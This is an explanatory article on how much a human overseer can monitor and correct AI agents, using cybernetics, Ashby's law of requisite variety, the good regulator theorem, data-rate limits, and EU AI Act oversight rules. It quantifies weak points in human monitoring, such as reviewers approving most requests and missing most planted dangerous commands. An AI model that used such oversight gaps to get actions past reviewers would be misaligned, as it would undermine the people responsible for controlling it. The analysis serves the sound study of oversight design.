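# Control-Theoretic and Requisite-Variety Models of Human Oversight Capacity

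## What does it mean to treat human oversight as a control channel?

Control-theoretic models of human oversight describe a person supervising AI systems much as an engineer describes a controller attached to a machine. The machine acts, the controller receives some information about what happened, and it sends back a correction. Each step takes time, and a person can take in and act on only so much in an hour. The models therefore treat the path from an AI system's behaviour, through a person's judgement, to a correction as a channel with limited capacity, called the oversight channel. They compare that capacity with the amount of behaviour that needs checking. This comparison matters more as companies deploy large numbers of AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code or sending messages. These agents can act far faster than a person can read.

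The approach comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in a 1948 book. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out a general theory of regulation in the field's first textbook, published in 1956. In his theory, a regulator is whatever acts to keep a system's outcomes within an acceptable set, and a disturbance is anything that would push them out of that set if uncorrected. His best-known result, the law of requisite variety, is that the range of disturbances a regulator can handle depends on the range of responses it has. In models of AI oversight, the regulator is the human overseer, with any tools and staff, and the disturbance is a faulty or unwanted AI action.

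Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied these ideas to people who supervise machines, beginning with machines operated from a distance. His *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* recounts that laboratory experiments had shown by 1965 how badly people steer a remote arm or vehicle when the signal is delayed, and that the lunar lander Surveyor then had the same problem in space. In 1967, William Ferrell and Sheridan described a way around the delay: the person gives the remote machine goals and limits, the machine makes fast corrections using its own sensors, and the person watches and steps in occasionally. This arrangement also helped when there was no signal delay but the machine had to react faster than its operator could. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied it to semi-autonomous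 undersea machines.

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it strictly as one or more people setting the starting conditions for a computer, adjusting it intermittently and receiving information from it, while the computer runs the control loop through its sensors and effectors. The name comes from an analogy with a manager, who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. One person can supervise many machines this way. The report, which grew out of a workshop on systems such as power plants and aircraft, also states that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in the system at once, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with full access to the information. Later models try to measure this difficulty.

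### The feedback loop

A thermostat is the usual introductory example of feedback, and each of its parts has a counterpart when a person supervises AI agents.

| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Person supervising AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable set | 19 to 21 °C | Actions that the person's organisation would accept |
| Disturbance | Cold air from an open window | A faulty action, such as deleting the wrong files |
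| Observe | Read the thermometer | Read a proposed command, a log or a summary |
| Judge | Compare the reading with the setting | Decide whether the action is acceptable |
| Correct | Switch the boiler on or off | Block or reverse the action, give new instructions, or stop the agent |

Human supervisors also do more than a thermostat does. Sheridan and Hennessy described a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments form a fast inner feedback loop, intervening and re-instructing form a slower one, and learning feeds back into planning at long intervals. Someone who supervises coding agents might glance at their output every few minutes, rewrite an agent's instructions once or twice a day, and revise the team's rules every month.

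All three parts of the basic loop have to work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that to intervene, people need enough understanding to recognise that something needs doing and enough causal influence to do it. The loop is not closed if a reviewer spots a bad action but lacks permission to stop the agent, or can stop the agent but cannot tell good code from bad. The paper warns that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real power to do so. The time the loop takes also matters. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, points out that agents move fast and can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread through a workflow.

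### Rules in advance, approval and monitoring

Control can also work without observation, which engineers call open-loop control. A heating timer, for example, switches the boiler on at six in the morning however warm the room is. A thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the temperature and adjusts the heating in response. For AI agents, the open-loop part of oversight consists of rules that people set in advance, such as a ban on agents touching the customer database. Software may enforce such a rule by checking every command, but the loop is still open for the human overseer because no person observes what the agent does and responds.

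Advance rules take none of the overseer's attention while the agents run, and they work at machine speed. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a fuel injection pump, which runs too quickly for a human to oversee and which engineers control entirely through limits set beforehand. But somebody has to foresee what the limits must cover. Manheim and Homewood argue that advance limits are enough on their own only where designers can formally describe all the relevant systems and scenarios, which is impossible where the context changes or the scope of action is open-ended. Designers can do this for a pump but not for a general-purpose agent with access to a company's email and code, so the agent still needs some closed-loop supervision.

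A person can exercise that supervision by approving each action before it happens, or by monitoring the agents as they run and stepping in when something looks wrong. People seem to move from approval to monitoring as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Newer users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than neglect. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many faults passed without an interruption.

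Approval is the stricter form of oversight only if the person actually judges each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The result supported a product change that Anthropic was announcing, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so people guarding their own systems may well do better. Still, 13.6% is far too low to count as control. The users who approved 97% of permission requests turned down 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that the form of the question matters and that the habit of clicking "yes" is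 specific to frequent, small requests.

### Oversight and control

Writers on AI often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood separate them by timing and by level. In their usage, control is technical and operational, happens before or during operation, and aims to prevent failures, as when a command is blocked. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or happens after the event, as when someone audits last month's logs. It often detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid future ones. Oversight that is meant to prevent something has to trigger a control at some point, so an alarm that flags an anomaly can help prevent a failure only if somebody can act on it.

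Gaube and colleagues count both monitoring and intervening as human oversight, and they divide it into layers. Real-time oversight covers single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers look at aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. The channel models mostly concern the real-time layer, which Manheim and Homewood would largely call control. Researchers and lawmakers still tend to call it oversight, and this broad usage does little harm if readers remember that a slow audit and a fast veto are subject to very different limits.

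### A reviewer with twenty agents

Suppose one person supervises 20 AI agents, and each agent takes 30 consequential actions an hour, meaning actions that could do real damage if wrong. The arrival rate (λ) is then 600 consequential actions an hour. Two per cent of them, or 12 an hour, are faulty. A careful review takes two minutes, so the person can review 30 actions an hour, which is the review rate (μ). Coverage, the share of consequential actions that a person reviews, is therefore 30 out of 600, or 5%. These round numbers are illustrative, but none is extreme.

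A reviewer who picks actions at random and never makes a mistake would catch 0.6 faults an hour on average, and the other 11.4 would go through. Reviewing every action carefully would take 20 people, one for each agent. If every action required approval from the one reviewer, the agents would have to wait, and their combined output would drop from 600 actions an hour to 30. A reviewer who tried to keep up with all 600 would have six seconds for each, and at that pace the approvals would probably come to resemble those of the paid testers.

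### Variety, entropy, mutual information and capacity

Counting actions is crude because some are harder to judge and some reviews reveal more than others. The models use four quantities from cybernetics and information theory to be more exact.

Variety is the number of distinguishable states something can be in or actions it can take. It can also be measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of that number. An agent that can take eight kinds of action has a variety of 8, or 3 bits.

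Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, is the average uncertainty about a variable whose values have probabilities p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Whether an action by one of the 20 agents is faulty has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, because a guess of "not faulty" is right 98% of the time.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. It equals the second variable's entropy minus the uncertainty that remains once you know the first. If a reviewer approves everything, the verdicts carry 0 bits about which actions are faulty, however many actions are reviewed. Perfect verdicts would carry the full 0.14 bits per action, and verdicts from a reviewer who catches half the faults and never blocks a sound action would carry about 0.06.

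Channel capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry information reliably. If one of four lights comes on each second and the viewer never misreads it, the capacity is 2 bits per second. Noise lowers the capacity. A yes-or-no signal that is randomly wrong 10% of the time has a capacity of about 0.53 bits per signal instead of 1.

Under these definitions, perfect verdicts on all 600 actions by the 20 agents would carry only about 85 bits an hour, or one bit every 42 seconds. Reading before the verdict fills the two minutes, so oversight depends a good deal on how much a person can take in.

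### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use, but it does not specify how much one person can oversee. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Most of these abilities count as control in Manheim and Homewood's terms.

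The article requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but it sets no maximum number of systems per person, minimum review time or level of coverage. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* page, which covers the organisations that use these systems, adds that overseers need competence, training, authority and support, but it does not set a workload limit either. If the 20 agents were screening job applicants, the sort of use the Act treats as high-risk, their operator could not tell from either article whether 5% coverage counts as effective.

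The requirement also does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

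Technical standards could supply the missing numbers, but they are late, which was one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

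## What does Ashby's law of requisite variety prove?

Ashby's law of requisite variety is a counting theorem that gives the smallest number of different outcomes a regulator can achieve, given how many disturbances it faces and how many responses it has. Whether that minimum constrains a person supervising AI agents depends on conditions that Ashby stated but later writers often leave out.

### A game on a table

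Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) derives the law from a game between two players, D (the disturbance) and R (the regulator). Both can see a table of letters. D moves first and picks a row. R, who knows which row D picked, then picks a column, and the letter where they cross is the outcome. R wins if it is the letter R wanted. The first table in the book has three rows and three columns:

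| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If R wants an *a*, R can always win by replying β to row 1, α to row 2 and γ to row 3. R can also force a *b* or a *c*. In Ashby's second table, which has five rows and four columns, R can always get an *a* but cannot get a *b* when D picks row 3, and the table contains no *c*.

Ashby assumes that no column of the table contains the same outcome twice, because little is true of every possible table. Under this condition, if R gives the same reply to two different rows, the outcomes will differ. R can therefore keep the outcome the same only by changing its reply every time D changes rows.

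The proof follows from that condition. Suppose the table has r rows and c columns, and R chooses one cell in each row. A given outcome appears at most once in each column, so it can fill at most c of R's r cells. Those cells must therefore contain at least r/c different outcomes. With nine rows and three columns, for example, R can't reduce the number of different outcomes below three.

### Eight faults and two repairs

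Suppose the 20 agents can cause eight kinds of fault, and the reviewer knows two repairs: restoring files from a backup (α) and revoking the agent's access (β). Each letter below stands for the state of the company's systems after a repair. The same repair leaves a different state after each kind of fault, so neither column repeats a letter.

| Fault | Repair α | Repair β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e |
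| 2 | e | a |
| 3 | b | f |
| 4 | f | b |
| 5 | c | g |
| 6 | g | c |
| 7 | d | h |
| 8 | h | d |

By the law, at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes must remain. The reviewer can reach that minimum by using α on the odd-numbered faults and β on the even-numbered ones, which leaves *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. To end in the same state after every fault, the reviewer would need at least eight repairs. Ashby summarized this by saying that only variety can destroy variety. In some tables of the same size, the reviewer can't get down to four outcomes. If the two columns had no letters in common, for example, eight would remain whatever the reviewer did.

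### The law in bits

With variety measured in bits, division becomes subtraction. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

In the example, that is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Doubling the number of repairs adds one bit to V_R and can lower V_O by at most one bit.

Counting gives a fault that occurs every hour the same weight as one that occurs once a decade. Ashby's second proof uses entropy instead, which takes account of how often things happen. The condition on columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), where E is the outcome and the vertical bar means "once you know". In words, once you know the response, you are at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance. The joint uncertainty of D and R can be split in two ways:

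H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

Replacing H(D|R) with H(E|R) can only increase the right-hand side, which then equals the joint entropy of R and E. That can't exceed H(R) + H(E), so

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

The quantity in brackets is the mutual information between disturbance and response. If all eight faults are equally likely and the reviewer follows the odd-and-even policy, it is 1 bit, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. A reviewer who chose repairs by coin toss would use both just as often, but the mutual information would be zero and all 3 bits would remain. If fault 1 made up half of all faults and the other seven shared the rest equally, H(D) would be only about 2.4 bits, and the minimum uncertainty left by any reviewer with two repairs would fall to about 1.4 bits.

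### Buffering

In many real situations, the same response to different disturbances leads to the same outcome because something absorbs the difference. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell makes various bites and blows negligible, with a fencer who has no armour and must parry each thrust. In his five-row table, R could respond with α every time and there would still be only three outcomes.

If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the same argument leaves at least r/(kc) outcomes, or in bits

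V_O ≥ V_D − V_R − log₂ k.

The entropy version subtracts a similar constant, K. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this effect buffering. Suppose an automatic safeguard made the eight faults indistinguishable in pairs, so that each repair led to only four different states. The minimum number of outcomes would fall from four to two, even though the reviewer learned no new repairs.

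A popular version of the law leaves out buffering and requires a regulator to have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes cybernetics as a scientific basis for designing AI agents, uses this version. Its theorem states that complete control requires V(R) ≥ V(E), where E is the environment, and also omits the condition on columns. Principia Cybernetica Web points out that this stronger version is false in general. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

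A veto is an even clearer exception. If the reviewer blocks a command before it runs, nothing happens, whichever of the eight faults it would have caused. The "block" column contains the same outcome eight times, and adding more kinds of fault wouldn't change that. Blocking everything would make the agents useless, so the reviewer must also let sound actions through. Two responses are enough for this if the reviewer can tell which actions are sound. A shortage of responses is therefore a more realistic worry for repairing damage than for approving actions, where the difficulty is knowing whether to approve or block.

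### Shannon's theorem on noise

Ashby saw the law as closely related to Theorem 10 in Claude Shannon's information theory. The theorem concerns a message that picks up noise on its way and a second channel that carries corrections. The second channel's capacity limits how much noise the corrections can remove. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby treats the disturbance as the noise, the regulator as the correction channel, and "nothing should change" as the message. He concludes that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. He returned to the link in a 1958 paper, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications*.

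One of the book's exercises illustrates the comparison with a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. For complete regulation, he would need 10 million bits of intelligence a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter, so he receives only 576,000 bits, less than 6% of what he needs. Even with perfect intelligence, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day, which is also too few.

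Ashby also applied the law to Hitler, whose control over Germany people commonly called total. He wrote that, under the law, this control amounted to only one man-power, though he added that the future would have to test the claim. The figure is a poor guide to whether a dictator gets what he wants, because most of what happens in a country may be irrelevant to his aims.

### Only differences that matter count

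The general, too, needs all 10 million bits only if every difference in the enemy's movements matters to him. Regulation succeeds as long as every outcome stays within the acceptable set. Each acceptable outcome appears at most once in a column, so a regulator with c responses can handle at most c times as many disturbances as there are acceptable outcomes.

In the repair table, a company with two repairs can recover from just two of the eight faults if it accepts only state *a*, but from all eight if it also accepts *b*, *c* and *d*. Relaxing the goal increases the number of recoverable faults, as adding repairs does, but it may not be worthwhile if the extra states are costly.

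The goal also determines which disturbances are worth distinguishing. A coding agent might write the same function in a thousand ways, but if the company would accept any of them, the reviewer has nothing to correct. Anyone who argues that people must lose control because AI systems have more variety than their overseers should therefore count only the variety that is relevant to the goal.

Having few outcomes does not guarantee that they are good. If the reviewer swapped the repairs, using β on the odd-numbered faults and α on the even-numbered ones, the results would be *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. There would still be four outcomes, the minimum under the law, but a company that accepts only *a* to *d* would reject them all.

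### What else the law leaves out

Requisite variety is necessary for control but not sufficient. In Ashby's game, R always knows which row D has picked, whereas a reviewer has to find out. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, a companion principle by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, adds that a regulator must be able to select an appropriate action. Without knowledge it would have to choose blindly, and the more kinds of disturbance there are, the less likely a blind choice is to work. Having more responses available can even make the choice harder.

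The game also leaves out how long R takes to respond and what resources each response uses. If one of the reviewer's repairs takes ten seconds and another takes a week, they count as two responses, even if the damage would spread to every customer within an hour.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to overlook other ways of controlling a system. Ashby would have accepted part of this. He wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment, because it states which arrangements of a rectangular table are possible. The law is certainly true of tables that meet his conditions. Whether a particular supervision job resembles such a table is an empirical question, and the answer is different for a veto than for a set of repairs.

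### The good regulator theorem

A regulator that has to choose the right response seems to need some understanding of the system it regulates. Conant and Ashby set out to prove that it does in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970).

Regulation can respond to an error after it occurs, or to the cause before the error occurs. A cow's brain increases heat production when its blood temperature falls, but nerves in the skin can trigger the same response by detecting cold air before the blood cools. Responding to the cause can, at least in principle, remove all the variation in outcomes, which responding to the error can never do. Approving commands before they run is closer to responding to the cause, while watching for damage is closer to responding to the error.

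The theorem concerns a system in state S, a regulator that produces a response R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so R is a function of S.

The main step is a lemma that an optimal regulator never allows two different outcomes from the same state. Suppose that it did, and that overall *a* occurs with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. The regulator could then produce *a* a little more often in that state. If this changed the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy of Z would drop from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, so the regulator could not have been optimal. An optimal regulator may still use several responses in one state if they all lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of them doesn't affect Z and leaves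 exactly one response for each state.

### Why critics think the title goes too far

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper refers to every good regulator, but the theorem covers only the simplest ones. They acknowledge this when they describe optimal regulators that are not models as "unnecessarily complex".

A more serious objection is that "model" here means only that the response is a function of the state. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator. Its angle is a function of the hole's position, because a constant is a function of anything, but the angle contains no information about the hole.

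Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the state perfectly. A regulator that only copied the state to its output would then count as a model without having inferred anything. Wentworth considers the original paper's claim false if "making a model" has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's structure from partial information.

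Low entropy is also an odd definition of success. In the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader describes a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tried to clean them would sometimes fail, so the outcome would vary, while one that did nothing would qualify as good because the outcome would be perfectly predictable. Other commenters replied that Conant and Ashby had defined their terms openly, and that one can often choose the outcome variable so that lower entropy means better results. Whoever applies the theorem makes that choice, so the theorem can't show that a regulator is pursuing the right goal.

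Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle. Wonham (2018) argues that, for a very general class of systems, perfect regulation requires an internal model. Thobani notes that this version is stricter, because each state of the source of disturbance must correspond to a different state of the controller, which rules out the fixed putter. But the spring in a bicycle's suspension would still count as a model, since its length follows the height of the ground. Thobani therefore proposes requiring that a model make predictions about the system that the regulator can use to guide its behaviour.

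### Later versions of the theorem

Wentworth repairs the theorem by changing the problem. Applied to oversight, the new problem has a reviewer who reads the agents' logs in the morning, takes notes, and rules on new requests in the afternoon using only the notes. Wentworth assumes that the rulings are optimal and that the notes are as short as they can be without making the rulings worse. He also assumes that the requests are varied enough that whenever two sets of logs support different beliefs about the agents, at least one possible request has a different best answer. Under these conditions, the notes must contain exactly the probabilities the reviewer should assign to the possible states of the system given the logs, which makes them a model in a much fuller sense. No human reviewer is optimal or keeps perfectly economical notes, but the result suggests why a reviewer needs more understanding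 to handle unpredictable requests than to follow a fixed routine.

Wentworth judged regulators by expected utility, the average value of the results, and was unsure whether the treatment of imperfect knowledge would also work for minimum entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version of the theorem for regulators that have imperfect knowledge and aim to minimize entropy.

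Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but define "model" differently. In their setup, an observer decides which joint states of an agent and its environment are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the agent, the observer can list the environment states that occur with it in that set, and treat the list as what the agent believes. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information, and that they always imply that the current joint state is good. The agent doesn't need to see its whole environment, though the proof covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

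This generality means that the model is partly the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator of a door, but it has only one state, so the "belief" attributed to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator must start by building a model. A timer that shuts down all 20 agents at midnight works without any understanding of them, like the doorstop. A reviewer trying to find out which agent corrupted a database is much more like a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

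## How much control does a bit of information buy?

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) shows that each bit of information a regulator gathers about a system can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty about the system's final state. The data-rate theorem is a related result from control engineering for errors that keep growing until somebody corrects them. Both results give very small numbers for a person supervising AI agents, because they count the bits in a correction, not the work of finding out what needs correcting.

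### One bit for one bit

The theorem compares closed-loop with open-loop control. Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the action it chooses. The entropy that the controller removes is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), and

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_open is the most entropy that any available action could remove from any starting distribution without an observation, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the action.

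Touchette and Lloyd give a short proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Once a controller has observed the system and picked an action, it is in the same position as an open-loop controller facing fewer possibilities. The uncertainty left after the observation is H(X|C) on average, and the action can remove at most ΔH_open of it. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller picked is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, since H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

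The entropy version of Ashby's law has the same form, with ΔH_open in place of buffering. This open-loop term can be large. For example, a script that resets every privacy setting to "on" at midnight removes all uncertainty about those settings without reading any of them. Information is valuable when no single action is right in every case.

### A sensor that errs one time in ten

Suppose an agent has left a privacy setting on or off with equal probability, and the company wants it on. The reviewer can either leave the setting alone or flip it. Neither action reduces the uncertainty by itself, so ΔH_open is zero. If the reviewer reads the setting through a monitoring tool that is wrong 10% of the time, the reading carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A reviewer who follows it ends up with the right setting 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The reviewer has removed 0.53 bits,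 the most the theorem allows.

The match is exact only because the setting was equally likely to be right or wrong. If it is wrong just 2% of the time, like the actions of the 20 agents, its entropy is 0.14 bits and the reading provides about 0.05 bits of information about it. Fewer than one in six of the settings that look wrong would actually be wrong, so a reviewer who flipped them all would leave 10% of settings wrong instead of 2%, and the uncertainty would rise to 0.47 bits.

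The reviewer can still use the 0.05 bits, but needs a better policy, such as checking again before flipping anything. A second, independent alarm about the same setting raises the chance that it is wrong to about 62%, at which point flipping it makes sense. The theorem gives an upper limit on what information can achieve, and a regulator can easily do worse. Touchette and Lloyd also describe limiting entropy as a prerequisite for control rather than the whole of it.

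### Errors that grow

A wrong setting stays equally wrong until someone fixes it, but many faults spread. A wrong price in a database gets into invoices, then into accounts. The simplest model of this has an error x that multiplies by m at each step:

x_next = m·x + u + w,

where u is the controller's correction and w is a small new disturbance. If m is greater than 1, the error grows without limit unless the controller acts. The data-rate theorem states that to keep it bounded, the channel from the observer to the controller must carry more than log₂ m bits per step.

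A counting argument shows why. Suppose the controller has narrowed the error to an interval of a certain width. After one step, the interval is m times as wide. A message of R bits can divide it into 2^R equal pieces and identify the one that contains the error. If 2^R is less than m, that piece is wider than the original interval, and the uncertainty grows at every step. Disturbances widen the interval a little more, so the rate generally has to exceed log₂ m rather than just equal it.

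Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example with m = 1.5 and disturbances of at most 0.5 in either direction. The theorem requires about 0.58 bits per step, and the observer sends one bit, which tells the controller whether the error is positive. If it is, the controller subtracts 1.5, and otherwise it adds 1.5. An error between 0 and 2 becomes a value between −0.5 and 3.5, and the correction brings it to between −2 and 2. The same happens in reverse for negative errors, so the error never leaves that range.

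One bit is also enough when disturbances are occasionally huge. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved that a controller needs exactly ⌊m⌋ + 1 different messages per step, where ⌊m⌋ is m rounded down. For any m below 2, that is two messages, or one bit. In their scheme, most bits give the sign of the error, but at set times the observer uses the bit to report whether the error is still within its expected range. If it isn't, the controller searches ever larger ranges until it finds the error again.

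When several errors grow independently, the required bit rates add up, and errors that would die out on their own need no bits. In continuous time, an error with growth rate g needs g/0.69 bits per unit of time, which is one bit per doubling time. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) derives a limit of this kind and notes that disturbances and slow communication can only raise the required rate.

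Keeping an error small takes more information than keeping it bounded. In the example with m = 1.5, one bit per step holds the error within 2 of the target, and two bits would hold it within 0.8. With m = 1.9, one bit would still stabilize the process, but the error could reach 10. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) includes a similar general result for systems with random noise. The minimum rate for stability doesn't depend on the noise, but the rate needed for any particular standard of performance does. A company that wants its database nearly correct therefore needs a higher rate than the data-rate theorem's minimum.

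### Why channel capacity isn't enough

Sahai and Mitter showed that a noisy channel's capacity doesn't determine whether it can stabilize a process, even though capacity already allows for noise. In their counterexample, m is again 1.5, and the observer sends the exact value of the error at every step, but half the messages get lost at random. An exact value can have endlessly many digits, so the channel's capacity is infinite. Whenever a message arrives, the controller cancels the whole error.

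The error grows during runs of lost messages. Each further loss is half as likely, but it multiplies the error by 1.5. Since 1.5 × ½ = 0.75 is less than 1, long runs add little to the average size of the error, which stays bounded. The squared error is multiplied by 2.25 with each loss, and since 2.25 × ½ = 1.125 is greater than 1, rare long runs make its average rise without limit. Whether the channel is good enough therefore depends on how much large errors matter to the supervisor, and a single capacity figure can't account for this.

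Shannon's definition of capacity lets the receiver wait for a long block of messages before decoding it and accepts a small, fixed chance of error. In a feedback loop, however, a mistake about the past keeps growing. Sahai and Mitter therefore defined "anytime capacity", which requires the receiver to keep revising its estimates of all earlier messages. The probability that any message at least d steps old is still wrong must be at most K·2^(−αd), where K is a constant and α sets how quickly this limit falls with delay. The anytime capacity at α is the highest rate at which a channel can meet this condition.

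They proved that keeping the average of the error's η-th power bounded requires an anytime capacity of at least log₂ m at α = η·log₂ m. For squared errors (η = 2) and m = 1.5, the chance that an old mistake remains uncorrected has to fall by a factor of 2.25 at every step, but over the lossy channel it falls by only a factor of 2.

Observing a process is easier than controlling it. Sahai and Mitter consider a second observer who watches a process that someone else has already stabilized and reports on it over the same lossy channel. The reports can have a bounded average squared error because mistakes in them don't affect the process. Similarly, an auditor who compiles a monthly report on the agents can tolerate gaps that would be disastrous for the person who has to stop the agents.

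A reviewer's lapses resemble lost messages. Suppose that faults keep arising, the damage from each doubles every ten minutes, and a reviewer checks every ten minutes and completely repairs whatever they notice. The average damage stays bounded only if the reviewer misses a fault in fewer than half of their checks, and the average squared damage only if they miss it in fewer than a quarter. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands, which is above both limits. Their task was different, though, and a real reviewer should be helped by the fact that a fault is easier to notice after it has doubled several times.

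The order in which a supervisor handles messages can matter too. In the second part of Sahai and Mitter's work, two processes share a channel that loses 40% of its bits, and the goal is to keep the average cubed error bounded. The error in one process grows by about 27% per step and in the other by 3.5%. Together they need 0.39 bits per step, less than the channel's capacity of 0.6. But if all the bits wait in a single queue, the channel can carry only about 0.38 bits per step with the reliability that the faster process requires. Giving priority to the faster process's bits solves the problem without a better channel.

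### Twenty growing faults

Suppose each of the 20 agents has caused one fault, the faults are independent, and each doubles in size every ten minutes. A fault left alone for an hour would grow to 64 times its original size. By the data-rate theorem, the corrections need 20 bits every ten minutes, or about 0.03 bits per second. A common estimate is that a person can deliberately process 10 bits per second. In theory, then, one reviewer could keep 6,000 such faults under control.

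Nobody could do that. The calculation is wrong, even if the reviewer responds without delay, because the theorem assumes that most of the hard parts of supervision are already solved.

It assumes that the controller knows how the process behaves. Okano and Ishii (2014), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, worked out what happens when it doesn't. By their formula, an error that multiplies by exactly 3 at each step requires 1.58 bits per step. If the controller knows only that the multiplier is between 2.5 and 3.5, it needs 2.04 bits, which is more than it would need for a multiplier known to be 3.5. If the range is 2 to 4, no data rate is enough. These results cover controllers that treat each past reading separately, and one that combined its readings might need fewer bits. Reviewers seldom know the growth rate of a software fault even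 to within ranges like these.

The theorem also assumes that the controller knows where to look for errors. It starts from a fixed list of quantities that can go wrong, but nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose agent. Naming one file in a million takes only 20 bits, but finding the faulty one may take hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that effective supervision requires a person to maintain a suitable mental model of a large, mixed stream of information, and that users often cannot keep up.

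A third assumption is that an encoder at the other end of the channel turns the state of the system into exactly the right message. In Sahai and Mitter's example, the encoder measures the error perfectly and sends only its sign. The reviewer of the agents has no encoder, and has to read a log for two minutes to extract a verdict that carries a fraction of a bit. Gaube and colleagues break this work into three parts: the relevant cues have to be available, the overseer has to notice them, and the overseer has to interpret them correctly. An alert can fail at any of the three, even if it contains very few bits.

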